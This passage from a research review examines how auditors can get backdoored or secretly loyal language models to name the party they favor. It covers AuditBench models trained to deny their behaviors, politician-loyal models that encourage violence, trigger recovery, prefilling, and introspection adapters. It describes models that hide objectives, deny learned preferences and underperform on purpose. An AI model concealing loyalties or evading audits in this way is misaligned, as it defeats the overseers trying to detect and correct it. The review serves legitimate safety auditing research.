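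The team had much more success when they followed the reversed examples with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward. They inserted each proposed trigger into ten requests and rewarded the model if the trigger caused misbehavior, with a bonus for short triggers. With five guesses, scores on the five backdoors rose from at most 0.008 to between 0.54 and 1.00. In four of the five cases, the reward stayed near zero for a time and then jumped. The method also earned high rewards on three other models with one of the backdoors, including a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1.

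It is debatable whether these answers are self-reports. The reversed examples came from the same data that created the backdoor, so the model had already practiced writing the trigger. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the guesses that worked. An outsider running the same tests could find a trigger in much the same way. The paper's samples of written reasoning don't settle the question, because in them the model discusses the user's request without explaining where the trigger came from. Still, reinforcement learning failed without the reversed examples, so trial and error alone was not enough.

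The method also requires the auditor to know the bad behavior in advance, which for a loyalty is most of what the auditor wants to find out. It also rewards any phrase that triggers the behavior, even if nobody implanted it. The coding model proposed many such phrases that led it to write insecure code. A developer would want to know about them, but they are false positives for someone trying to trace a deliberate backdoor. All five models had a backdoor, so the scores don't measure how often a clean model would propose a convincing trigger.

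### The entity as trigger or as beneficiary

An entity can be the trigger of a conditional loyalty, its beneficiary, or both. Norway, for example, is the trigger if mentioning it makes the model turn favorable, and the beneficiary if something else, such as a deadline, makes the model favor Norway.

A beneficiary should usually be easier for the model to name than a trigger, because it is part of what the model does. The auditor can ask about the behavior without making the model work backward from it to the cause. If the model's replies contain "Norway", training has also made the model more likely to write that word, whereas the model only reads a trigger.

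General knowledge also helps a model more in naming a beneficiary than in naming a trigger. A model that tends to recommend Equinor can use familiar facts to connect it to Norway, but there were no such facts about the invented people in the reversal experiments. A trigger can be arbitrary, and nothing about Norwegian suppliers suggests deadlines.

The advantage shrinks if the name occurs only in users' messages, as in the "the first bid" example, because naming the beneficiary may then be as hard as naming a trigger. The word-game models could often hint at a word that only the user had said, but they pursued that word in every game, without needing a trigger.

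In one AuditBench model, a connection to Anthropic both triggers the favor and determines who receives it. The model gives uniformly positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. Shenoy and colleagues report that neither this model nor another from AuditBench ever described its behavior when asked directly. With an adapter, the two models did so in 22% and 26% of answers. Because the grading was lenient, the first model may have named Anthropic less often than that.

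None of these studies compared the two roles directly. A fair test would train one model to become favorable when a user mentions Norway and another to favor Norway when a user mentions a deadline. Both models would train on the same number of examples, with "Norway" appearing equally often in the replies. Matching models for Portugal would make it possible to measure the naming lift.

If the auditor is willing to suggest names, a trigger is easier to find when it is an entity than when it is some other condition. The auditor can put each of about 200 countries into the same request and see which one changes the reply. That search would miss a model that favors Norway only when there is a deadline, unless the request happened to mention one, and the auditor can't list every possible condition to test.

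## Direct tests on models trained to favor a named party

Two research teams have trained models to favor a real party and then asked the models about it. Lamerton and Roger trained models to be loyal to one politician. AuditBench, a collection of 56 models by Sheshadri and colleagues, includes models trained to favor Russia's interests and others trained to praise researchers from Anthropic uncritically. Models that learned these behaviors from examples mostly failed to report them. Models that learned from documents describing the behavior often reported it, but they may only have been repeating the documents.

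### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each model learned to encourage extreme acts, including political violence and sabotage, but only when the user already had extreme views and acting on them would help a particular politician. Otherwise, it was supposed to behave like an ordinary assistant.

The models learned the behavior, so a failure to learn it can't explain their later denials. In 200 new conversations that met the condition, each model showed the behavior about 70% of the time. Each showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations that didn't meet the condition, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. A fourth model, also with 7 billion parameters, was trained without any examples of refusal and showed the behavior 77% of the time, but it also favored similar politicians.

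The researchers then audited the models at five levels of knowledge.

| Level | What the auditor knows | What the auditor wants to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | A hidden objective |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | The name, the condition and the behavior |
| 3 | The condition as well | The name and the behavior |
| 4 | The name, but not the condition | The condition and the behavior |
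| 5 | The name and the condition | Confirmation |

At each level, each model answered ten direct questions three times, giving 30 answers per model. One question was whom the model was secretly loyal to, when the loyalty took effect, and what the model did then. The next table shows the share of answers that revealed the loyalty.

| Model | Levels 1, 2 and 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
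| 1.5 billion parameters | 0% | 10% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 0% | 17% | 13% |
| 7 billion, no refusals in training | 0% | 7% | 10% |
| 32 billion | 0% | 10% | 33% |

Four less direct techniques also found nothing at levels 1 to 3. One was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first few words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Lamerton and Roger also trained three models on data in which a small minority of examples were poisoned. Those models learned the loyalty too, but direct questions revealed it in at most 3% of answers, even at level 4.

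### What the zeros support

When none of n answers is a success, the upper end of the usual 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

For 30 answers this is about 11%.

Levels 2 and 3 are the relevant ones because the auditor asks about a loyalty without supplying the name. None of the four models' 240 answers at those levels was a success, so pooling them gives a tighter upper bound of about 1.6% on the success rate.

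That figure is too optimistic because the formula assumes 240 independent answers. The answers came from at most 20 different questions, each put to four closely related models three times, and a question that works badly on one of these models will probably work badly on the others. If all twelve answers to a question always agreed, there would be only 20 independent observations and the upper bound would be 16%. The correct upper bound is somewhere between the original figure and 16%. An auditor who can collect 240 answers would learn more by asking 240 different questions.

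The scoring matters even more than the sample size. Lamerton and Roger had a second model judge each answer, then checked every positive verdict by hand. To count, an answer had to name the politician, give the right condition and describe the right behavior. They told the judge to reject answers that named the right politician but gave the wrong condition. The zeros therefore show that no model described its whole loyalty, but some models may still have named the politician.

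The judge's instructions were strict for a good reason, since models under pressure invent loyalties. Even with these instructions, only 71 of the 106 answers that the judge flagged were confirmed by a manual check. But the name alone would be very useful to an auditor who wants to know which party a model favors, and measuring naming lift would correct for invented names.

The transcripts may already show whether the trained models can name the politician. One prefilled opening ended with "My loyalty is to" and didn't include the politician's name, so completing it with that name would count as naming. Someone could count how often the trained models and the original Qwen models each did this. Measuring the naming lift properly would also require models trained in the same way to favor a different politician.

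### When the question supplies the name

At level 4, the auditor had already said whom the model favored, so the 7% to 17% don't count as naming. The model supplied the condition and the behavior. The original Qwen models never gave a matching description, even at level 5, so a habit of agreeing with the auditor doesn't explain these answers.

Some of the successes may not have been reports, because Lamerton and Roger count a detection when a model either admits the loyalty or displays it. In one transcript, the auditor told the 32-billion-parameter model that it knew who the model's target was, and asked what activated the loyalty. The model responded as if the auditor were a supporter looking for ways to help the politician. It then wrote the supporter's next message and answered it with operational advice. This exposed the loyalty by showing the favoring behavior again, but the model never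 said that it had a loyalty. That transcript came from one of the indirect techniques, but the published rates for direct questions don't separate admissions from displays either.

The reversal curse may explain why the name helps so much. In the published examples, the user mentions the politician and the model reacts. A level 4 question also mentions the politician, so it resembles the input that training tied to the behavior. A level 3 question gives the condition and asks for the name, which the model didn't have to work out in training because the user had already mentioned it. The sample is too small to confirm this explanation, since 17% of 30 answers is only five.

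An auditor with a list of suspects could offer the model each name in turn. Lamerton and Roger tried this at level 5 with the 7-billion-parameter model, using all five techniques. The true politician's name led to a detection in 18% of 50 attempts, and four substitute names led to one in 4% to 8%. The rate was higher for the true name, but its interval runs from about 10% to 31% and overlaps with the others. Testing 200 candidates with 50 attempts each would take 10,000 attempts for every condition the auditor considered plausible.

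Long conversations did no better than direct questions. Petri, an automated auditor that plays the user, held 20 conversations with each model at each level. It never set off the behavior at levels 1 to 3. At level 5 it did so in 40% to 70% of conversations with the trained models, but the original 1.5-billion-parameter model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations.

Reading the training data worked much better than questioning the model. In the dataset where 12.5% of the examples were poisoned, a monitoring model gave seven of 100 sampled conversations its highest level of concern, and five of the seven were poisoned. An auditor who can see the data should start by reading it, and questioning the model matters most when the data is unavailable.

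### Russia and Anthropic in AuditBench

All the AuditBench models play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, made by a fictional company. The main set is based on Llama 3.3 70B. After implanting a behavior in a model, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model not to confess to it, using one of two kinds of training.

For demonstration training, the team used 3,000 conversations that drew on the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones, training the models only on the assistant's side of each. For synthetic document fine-tuning, the team used 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which researchers had caught PRISM-4 showing the behavior.

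The team measured confession rates with 50 general prompts, such as a question about what the model is optimizing for that users don't know about. Because the prompts are unrelated to the behavior, a model that confesses to favoring Russia has to supply the name "Russia" itself, so confessing to this behavior is almost the same as naming the favored entity.

In their announcement of the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues reported average confession rates of about 51% for document-trained models and about 9% for demonstration-trained ones before any training against confession. Rates varied somewhat between behaviors, but every document-trained model confessed frequently, including the two that favored Russia and Anthropic. Most of the demonstration-trained models did not confess reliably. Training against confession then lowered the rates sharply in both groups.

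The announcement calls the 9% a surprising demonstration of introspection, since nothing in the training demonstrations describes the behavior. But much of the 9% could be guesswork. The original Llama in *Did you lie?* falsely confessed to four of the 14 behaviors almost a fifth of the time. If it never confessed to the other ten, its average would be between 5% and 6%. The comparison is rough because the prompts were different, but false confessions at that rate could account for more than half of the 9%.

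The same rate would mean much more for a political loyalty. Prasanna and colleagues found a false-confession rate of at most 1.5% for favoring Russia, so a demonstration-trained model that named Russia in 9% of its answers would be well above that. An average across 14 behaviors can't show whether the Russia model reached 9%.

The 9% may also be low because the model that wrote the demonstration conversations was instructed to keep the behavior hidden. Some of those conversations may contain evasions, and the models trained on them could have learned a little concealment before the team began to train for it. A cleaner experiment would remove every exchange about the assistant's own motives from the demonstrations.

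### Confession as recall

A model trained on documents stating that PRISM-4 favors Russia can name Russia as the party it favors by recalling those documents. The system prompt in the test identifies the model as PRISM-4, so the name works like the codename "City 50337" in the Locations task, except that the model didn't have to infer the fact attached to it.

This explanation fits another detail of the documents, which say that PRISM-4 denies having the behavior. A model that acted out everything in the documents would have denied it too, yet these models confessed about half the time. Evidently, they repeated what the documents said about PRISM-4 more readily than they imitated its denials. Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap with their fictitious chatbots.

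Still, the documents did change how the models behaved. The Russia model does slant its policy discussions, so its admission could draw on either the description in the documents or its own disposition. An experiment could distinguish these by training one model on both documents that describe a preference for Norway and conversations that favor Sweden. If the model named Norway when asked, it would be repeating the documents, whereas if it named Sweden, it would be reporting something it had learned from its own conduct.

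A simpler check is to leave "PRISM-4" out of the system prompt. The slant toward Russia may weaken without the label, so the auditor would have to measure it again under the new prompt. If the slant survived but the confessions stopped, recall would probably explain the earlier confessions.

Recall can still help an auditor, since a model with a real loyalty may have been trained on news reports about its maker, as Grok 4 apparently was. But anyone who plants a secret loyalty has good reason to keep descriptions of it out of the training data. The models trained on demonstrations are therefore a better guide to how a secretly loyal model would answer, and they named the favored party less often.

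### Ignorance or refusal

When a model trained on demonstrations says that it has no hidden preferences, it may lack usable information about the preference, or it may have the information and withhold it. Better ways of getting past the denial are worth developing only if the model has the information.

Lamerton and Roger's models are probably closer to ignorance. Their training data showed when to help and when to refuse, and the paper describes no separate training to deny the loyalty. The training also kept the models' replies to ordinary messages close to those of the original Qwen models, which had no such loyalty. A question about loyalties that mentions neither the politician nor an extreme plan is much like an ordinary message, so the model may give the answer the original would have given, as Goel and colleagues' models may have done when the code was missing.

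Results from the AuditBench models are harder to interpret because the published audits tested the models after they had been trained not to confess. In one audit, an investigator agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then submitted up to ten guesses about its behavior. In ordinary chat, the agent rarely discovered the favoritism toward Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave it a tool that makes the model write the *user's* next message, because any secrecy the model has learned may apply only when it writes as the assistant.

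The results changed completely. The model produced users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, and the agent followed up by comparing how the model treated staff from different AI companies. It identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on a document-trained model and in 14 of 16 on a demonstration-trained one. (Both had been through the milder of the two kinds of training against confession.)

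So the word "Anthropic" was available to the model in some form, even though the assistant didn't volunteer it. This isn't yet evidence that the model was keeping a secret, because leakage alone could have put the word into the messages of imaginary users. The model also never said that it treats Anthropic's staff differently; the agent worked that out by testing.

The tool's success on the demonstration-trained model is a little surprising, because that model was trained to write only the assistant's replies, not the users' messages. Perhaps the replies mentioned Anthropic often enough to make the name more likely everywhere. The tool's prompts, which a second model wrote for an exercise about AI safety, may also have steered the conversation toward AI companies. Giving the same prompts to the original Llama would show how often it invents users from Anthropic.

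A similar tool, which has the model continue plain text outside any chat, was the most successful overall. With it, the agent found the behavior in about 87% of runs on document-trained models with the milder training against confession. These models had learned from documents, which may explain why they revealed the most when writing them. On demonstration-trained models with the stricter training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points. Either the stricter training hid the information from every tool, or there was less to find.

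### Pushing a model to be honest

Sheshadri and colleagues applied a steering vector meant to make the models answer honestly. If a silent model were only refusing, this should have produced true confessions. But the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. Across all the models, it found the right behavior in 22.3% of runs with steering, compared with 35.5% using ordinary chat.

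This may mean that the model doesn't know its preference and has to make something up, but the vector could just as well represent a tendency to admit things rather than honesty. It comes from a single pair of answers to a question about a different hidden flaw, playing down users' worries. In the honest answer the model admits to the flaw, and in the dishonest one it denies having any such goal. If the vector represents admitting things, a model steered with it would confess whether or not it had anything to confess, even if it knew its real preference.

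A better vector would come from pairs in which the honest answer is sometimes "no". The auditor should also apply the vector to a model with no implanted preference. If that model starts naming countries too, the confessions are not evidence of an implanted preference.

### Models that know but deny

Some models that don't disclose information when asked clearly have it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One, based on Google's Gemma 2 9B, learned to answer personal questions as if every user were a woman, and another as if every user were a man. The data never stated the user's gender, so the models had to infer it.

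When asked directly, the models said they had no way of knowing. But when the researchers wrote the first few words of the answer for them, or had them write the user's message, a second model reading the output could identify the gender more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models had therefore been refusing to answer when asked directly.

The result shows that a model *can* deny a fact it has learned. It doesn't show that this is usually why a model fails to name the party it favors, because the researchers deliberately taught these models both the fact and the denial. The auditor was also told what kind of secret to look for and had only two answers to choose from. Picking one country out of about 200 would be much harder.

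The same paper complicates the choice between ignorance and refusal. Cywiński and colleagues also looked for the secrets in the models' activations, with tools such as the logit lens. These tools helped, but they were less effective than prefilling when prompts directly demanded the secret. The team explains that a model can refuse such a demand without calling up the secret, by recognizing the kind of question and giving a stock reply. In many of the refusals, the secret was therefore not active anywhere the tools could find it.

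A model that favors Norway could deny it in this way. The denial would be false, and the information would be somewhere in the model's weights, but its activations would not represent Norway while it answered. A lie detector that compares what a model says with what its activations represent would therefore miss the false denial. An auditor who wants to look inside the model should do so while it is comparing Norwegian and Danish bids, not while it is answering questions about its loyalties.

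### Warming up the secret

If the secret is often inactive, a conversation that activates it should make the name easier to get. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, supports this. The researchers trained 20 models to play a guessing game based on Taboo, in which each model gave hints about one secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the model's training data.

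When asked directly, with questions such as "What's your secret word?", the models gave the word in 0% of attempts. Prefilling the answer with a phrase like "My secret word is" raised this to only 2%. With the same kind of prefill after three turns of the game, the models gave the correct word 57.5% of the time.

The jump is large, but the three turns also filled the conversation with hints. A separate model that saw only a Taboo model's hints guessed the word nearly as often, 54.5% of the time. The Taboo models might also have been guessing the word from their own hints. The comparison isn't exact, because the separate model saw hints given in reply to different prompts, but it suggests that any special knowledge of the word added little.

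The Taboo game also shows that a model can have a concept but learn to avoid the word for it in one language. In the later paper, prefilling mostly failed on the Taboo models. Cywiński and colleagues found that fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the secret word in English, and prefilling worked noticeably better when they asked for the word in another language. Agarwal's recipe model may have had the same problem with "garlic". A model that won't write "Norway" in English might therefore answer "Norvège" in French, which an auditor can easily test.

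These results suggest that an audit would work better if the auditor first asked the model for advice on several decisions in which Norway has a stake, then asked in the same conversation which country its advice tends to favor. To check whether a correct answer adds information, the auditor can show the same conversation to a model that wasn't trained to favor Norway and ask it the same question. If both models name Norway equally often, the advice alone revealed the loyalty and the trained model's answer added nothing.

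### Whether larger models would answer differently

None of these experiments used a model near the current frontier. Among the models Lamerton and Roger tested, size made no difference at levels 1 to 3, where the model with 32 billion parameters named the party no more often than the one with 1.5 billion. At level 5, where a model only had to confirm what the auditor already knew, the largest model did so in 33% of its answers, compared with 7% to 13% for the others. It gave only 30 answers, so the confidence interval runs from 19% to 51%.

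In a related test, Anthropic applied a more realistic audit, the one it performs on Claude models before release, to three models that behaved as saboteurs. The automated auditing agent exposed only one of them by itself. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behavior. Anthropic concluded that the full audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was an overt saboteur.

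A loyalty that appears only under a narrow condition would be harder to catch, because most transcripts would show no sign of it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that ordinary conversation also often failed to bring out AuditBench's preference for Russia, so the investigator agent had no behavior to recognize. In such cases the auditor has only the model's own answers to rely on, and these models' answers have been the least informative.

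## Adapters that make a model report what it learned

Models that learned a loyalty from examples rarely name its beneficiary when asked, but an auditor could attach an adapter trained to make models report what they learned. To make such an adapter, researchers have fine-tuned hundreds or thousands of models with known behaviors, then trained a single additional adapter that makes each model state its own behavior. In one narrow setting, models with the adapter named their hidden topics almost perfectly. Adapters for a wider range of behaviors are less accurate, and they often make models report behaviors they don't have.

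### Naming a hidden topic

Goel and colleagues call their method Diff Interpretation Tuning. They made 4,760 versions of a small model, each with its own rank-1 adapter, its own topic and its own trigger code. They set 100 versions aside for testing and used the other 4,660 to train a single rank-16 reporting adapter, A. For each version Mᵢ with topic yᵢ, they attached A and trained it to answer the question q, "What topic were you trained on?", with yᵢ. The training minimizes

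L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log P(yᵢₜ | q, yᵢ,<ₜ ; Mᵢ ⊕ A)

where n is the number of versions, yᵢₜ is token t of the correct answer, yᵢ,<ₜ is the part of the answer before it, and ⊕ means attaching an adapter. Only A changes during training. The question is always the same, so on a version that A has never seen, the right answer can only come from that version's weights.

On the 100 test versions of Qwen3-4B, the average score rose from 1.21 without the adapter to 4.76 out of 5, and 87% of the guesses scored a 5. The other four models averaged between 4.14 and 4.82. The test topics included Lady Gaga, the NBA and the playwright Tom Stoppard. Since the question contains none of these names, a score of 5 is close to what the first section calls naming.

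The test versions also serve as controls for each other, because they were all asked the same question but had different topics. An adapter that always answered "Lady Gaga" would have been right about once in 100 tries. If a 5 counts as naming, the average naming lift is about 87 percentage points.

An outside investigator, an agent built on GPT-5.1, did far worse than the adapter. Even with access to both the original and fine-tuned models and 100 queries, it rarely found the topic. An outsider needed the trigger code to match the adapter. When the team put the code before each of 20 ordinary questions, a second model that read the replies scored 4.73.

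The reporting adapter still worked on versions whose trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. It scored 4.66 when the character came at the start of the message and 4.58 when it came at a random position. It also worked on versions with adapters of up to rank 64. When the team changed all of a version's weights instead of adding an adapter, the score stayed high for one model (4.58) but fell to 2.75 for Qwen3-4B.

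These topics were easy to name in one respect, because the training replies were full of references to them. The basketball version, for example, was trained to write "NBA". A model that argues for Norway's positions without mentioning Norway would be a harder case. The team's news experiment comes closer to it, because the models trained on stories that never included the headline. A separate adapter recovered the headlines with average scores of 4.22 and 4.56, while the unaided models scored 1.00. But the headline's content was scattered through the stories, so the adapter had to summarize rather than infer an unstated beneficiary.

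### Triggers and unfamiliar behaviors

Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the three-digit trigger code instead of the topic. It failed on all 100 test versions of all five models. Random guessing would have been right about once in 1,000 tries.

They compare the task to a short computer program that prints "yes" if a scrambled form of its input matches a stored value, and "no" otherwise. Reading the program shows what it can print, but finding an input that produces "yes" is extremely hard. A model could similarly contain a detector for its trigger from which the trigger is hard to recover. They call this explanation partly speculative. Three random digits are also about the least meaningful trigger possible, and "Norway" might be easier to recover because the model already has a concept of it.

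The adapters also did not work outside the task they were trained on. For Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news versions and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic versions, about the same as with no adapter. An adapter trained on topics therefore can't be expected to report a loyalty. An adapter trained on loyalties might, and it would be cheap to build at this scale, since the team estimated the computing cost of each Qwen3-4B version at under two cents. A researcher could train a few thousand small models to favor different companies, politicians and states, train an adapter on all of them except those that favor Norway, and measure the naming lift directly on the Norway models.

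### Training on many kinds of behavior

Shenoy and colleagues tried to make the method general by using more varied behaviors and larger models. Their introspection adapter is a LoRA trained on models from up to eight categories.

| Category | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate underperformance | 28 | Answers math questions correctly only with a password |
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
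| Backdoors | 100 | Adds errors only when fixing spelling |
| Harmful habits, many mixed with distracting quirks | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Decision rules | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
| Benign roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-focused medical expert |

None of the categories is built around favoring a party, so a report of a loyalty would require the adapter to generalize.

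The supervised stage uses essentially the same loss as before, but with many different questions about the model's behavior. The team then used preference training to try to reduce false reports. They held back a tenth of the models from the supervised stage, collected the adapter's reports on them, and had a second model score each report from 1 to 10. They paired reports that scored at least 7 with reports that scored at least 2 points lower. They also added correct descriptions as good examples and descriptions of unrelated behaviors as bad ones. The training then made the better report in each pair more probable relative to the worse one.

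Supervised adapters worked much better on larger models. On new models from familiar categories, adapters for Qwen3 models produced correct descriptions in 37.7% of answers at 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size.

Transfer to unfamiliar behaviors was much weaker. With the 14-billion-parameter model, increasing the number of training categories from one to seven raised the rate on familiar categories from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then stopped improving.

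### Results on AuditBench

The main adapter, for Llama 3.3 70B, did better. Shenoy and colleagues gave it to AuditBench's investigator agent, which identified the hidden behavior in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads a model's internals. When they attached the adapter and asked the models directly, 50 of the 56 correctly described their hidden behavior at least once, even though they had been trained not to confess.

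Neither figure measures how often models name the entity they favor. The lenient grader for direct answers accepts any report of the right category of behavior, so "I promote one country's interests" could pass for the models that favor Russia. Shenoy and colleagues chart rates for each behavior but don't discuss the Russia models, and rates graded this way can't show how often a model said "Russia". Someone could find out by searching the answers for the word and comparing the count with the count for the other AuditBench models under the same adapter.

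The models used to train an adapter also affect what it reports. Adding the benign roles to the training set lowered the average rate of correct descriptions from 40.5% to 25.6% for the AuditBench models whose behaviors resemble misalignment. The team suspects that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to describe harmful behavior. An adapter trained without any examples of loyal models might be similarly biased against reporting a loyalty.

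### When the behavior was there from the start

These tests assume the auditor has a clean original to build the training models from. If a company has trained a preference for itself into every model it releases, there is no clean original. Shenoy and colleagues tested this case with two AuditBench models, the one that flatters researchers from Anthropic and one that cheats on programming tests.

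In the usual order, they trained the adapter on variants of a clean model, then attached it to a model that had acquired the behavior separately. The two models described their behaviors in 22% and 26% of answers. In the other order, they started with the model that already had the behavior, taught its variants other behaviors, and trained the adapter to report only those. The rates fell to 8% and 10%.

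A drop is expected because every variant had the old behavior and no training answer mentioned it. If anything, the training taught the adapter to leave it out. The rates still stayed above the unaided models' 0%, which suggests the adapter had learned something more general than how to spot the latest change. But 8% to 10% is low enough that false reports could easily outnumber true ones.

### Invented reports

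Introspection adapters often report behaviors that the model doesn't have, usually behaviors from the adapters' own training set. Shenoy and colleagues say the problem is especially severe when they attach the adapter to the original model. They also note that the rate of correct descriptions counts only true reports, so it doesn't reflect the false ones.

An auditor would have to tell correct guesses from false ones, as one of the published samples shows. The sample lists five guesses about one of the models that comply with harmful requests in a cipher. The first, that the model plays down medical emergencies, is a false guess that this adapter often produces. The second, that the model follows instructions uncritically, was correct.

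A single report can be weak evidence, as the results on deliberate underperformance show. With the adapter attached, two models that underperform on purpose claimed some form of this behavior in 33.0% of answers. AuditBench models, which don't have the behavior, claimed it in 15.8%. A model that underperforms on purpose is therefore about twice as likely to make the claim. If one model in 100 does so, a single such answer raises the probability that a given model is one of them from 1% to only about 2%.

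An adapter trained only on models with loyalties would probably report some loyalties that don't exist. If every model in its training set favored some country, it would never have been trained to answer "none" and might name a country for a neutral model. Adding neutral models to the training set, with "I have no such preference" as the correct answer, should help. The auditor should also attach the same adapter to models with other loyalties, because naming lift subtracts the names that the adapter produces for every model.

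Shenoy and colleagues also trained an adapter partly on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model has a particular behavior. It reached over 90% accuracy, which suggests that an auditor could ask about each country in turn. But if the false positive rate were 10%, a list of 200 countries would produce about 20 false alarms.

### An adapter for one model

In July 2026, Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the introspection adapter on seven Qwen3-14B models with hidden behaviors and one control. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers described the behavior. Every question was a hit for a model that slips French phrases into its replies, but none were for a model that switches entirely to French. When they retrained the French-phrase behavior with different LoRA settings, its hit rate fell from 100% to 10%.

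Even the adapter's perfect scores may overstate its ability. Kutsyk and Zieliński reconstructed its default training split and found that the two behaviors on which it scored 1.00 were in the training portion, although they couldn't confirm that the released adapter had used that split.

Their alternative is to train a separate adapter for each suspect model, using the data that produced it. They first compute a behavior direction v, the average difference between the model's activations on its fine-tuning prompts and on neutral prompts. They then train the adapter on general questions about the model's habits, with the loss

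L = L_CE + λ_A L_A + λ_S L_S

L_CE rewards fluent answers that mention no particular behavior. L_A pushes the model's activations toward the behavior while the model talks about itself. It is the average over several layers of max(0, η − cos(h, v)), where h is the model's activation and η is the target cosine similarity, set to 0.2. L_S keeps the model describing the behavior in plain English instead of performing it, for example by answering in French.

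The new adapters had an average hit rate of 0.66 across the eight models, compared with 0.39 for the introspection adapter. They also reported false behaviors in 29% of answers, compared with its 59%. Labels from independent raters imply a smaller improvement, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7.

For a model that favors Norway, this method would come close to deliberately causing leakage. If v points toward Norway, holding the activations near v should make the word "Norway" more likely in any answer, even one about a stranger's preferences. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants the name, but the answer would be poor evidence that the model can identify its own loyalty.

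The method also requires the fine-tuning data, and an auditor who has the data can read it. It adds most when a model has learned something that isn't obvious from its data. One of the eight models had learned only to answer numbers with the old German names of cities, such as Danzig, and began to bring up German nationalism unprompted. It is the closest of the eight to a model that favors a state. Here the introspection adapter did better, describing the broader tendency in 37 of 500 answers, compared with 13 for the new method. In one of the 37, the model said it would play a Prussian officer inspecting a parade. An auditor could guess the country from that, though the model never said it favored Germany. (The raters accepted only about 30% of the answers that the automatic judge had classed as broad, so both counts are probably too high.)

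### Changes that nobody intended

A model can also come to favor a company without anyone planning it, as Grok 4 may have done. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (August 2026), Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether adapters can make a model report unplanned changes. They collected 213 fine-tuned models that others had published for their own purposes and measured how each model's behavior had changed on 1,523 safety prompts. They then trained adapters to make a model report whether it had become safer or riskier in a given category, such as fraud.

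They also redesigned the adapter. In the standard version, one layer's output is

h = W₀x + Δh + BAx

where W₀x comes from the original weights, Δh comes from the fine-tuning and BAx comes from the reporting adapter. The reporting adapter sees only x, the layer's input. In the new version,

h = W₀x + B[A₁N₁(W₀x) ; A₂N₂(Δh)]

where N₁ and N₂ rescale their inputs and the semicolon joins two lists. This adapter receives the effect of the fine-tuning as a separate input, so it doesn't have to pick it out of the mixture.

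The hardest test used new models and new safety categories. On Qwen3-14B, the new adapter gave the right direction of change (safer, riskier or unchanged) 56.3% of the time, and the standard one did so 47.0% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 48.4%. On Gemma 3 12B, the new adapter scored 51.9%, barely above the 51.0% from always giving the most common answer.

These results are much weaker than those on implanted behaviors, even though the question supplied the category and allowed only three answers. Unplanned changes may be smaller or more mixed, and the team had far fewer models to train on. An accidental loyalty would probably be harder for an adapter to report than any in AuditBench.

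### Training a model to admit mistakes

The adapters described so far train a model on answers about its behavior. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained honesty more generally, on a task unrelated to hidden objectives. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer to a factual question and, when asked, admitted that the answer was false. In the other half, it answered correctly and confirmed that the answer was true.

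They then gave the model several tasks, each with a secret instruction in the system prompt. In one, the model was told to book conference visitors only on American Airlines, despite the much higher prices, and to keep this confidential. Afterward, they asked it a multiple-choice question about whether it had hidden goals. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of real secrets found with the share of admissions that were true, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The score was 0 before the training and 0.98 after it. The model's answers to follow-up questions revealed none of the details of the secret instruction before the training and between 28% and 100% after it, depending on the task.

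The result depended on the model making the mistakes itself. When the team trained it only to admit wrong answers already present in the conversation, follow-up questions recovered no details on any task. The training also reduced how often the model obeyed its system prompt in conflicts with a user, from 72% to 61%. Some of the extra confessions may therefore reflect weaker obedience to the instruction to keep the secret.

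The model could read this airline preference in its prompt, although the preference resembles a secret loyalty. The trained model could even report the secret instructions, though in less detail, when questioned about tasks that an ordinary GPT-4.1 had carried out, so this kind of reporting doesn't require access to anything in the weights. Li and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to objectives that a model acquires in training, and that honesty can help only if a model can put its objective into words. Their method suits a model that withholds its loyalty, but it might not help with one that can't name it.

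### Eliciting knowledge or decoding weights

When an adapter makes a model say "Norway", the model may already have had the answer and lacked only a way to express it, or the adapter may have learned to translate changes in the weights into words, as an outside tool might. Shenoy and colleagues favor the first view, but they don't claim that the reports are introspection in Binder and colleagues' strict sense.

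Their best evidence comes from adapters too small to contain much of a translation. When they replaced the full adapter for Qwen3-14B with a single fixed vector added at one layer, correct reports were 2.38 times as common as with no adapter. A rank-1 adapter on one layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. A fixed vector is the same for every model and every token, so it can't hold the words for dozens of different behaviors, and those words must come from the fine-tuned models.

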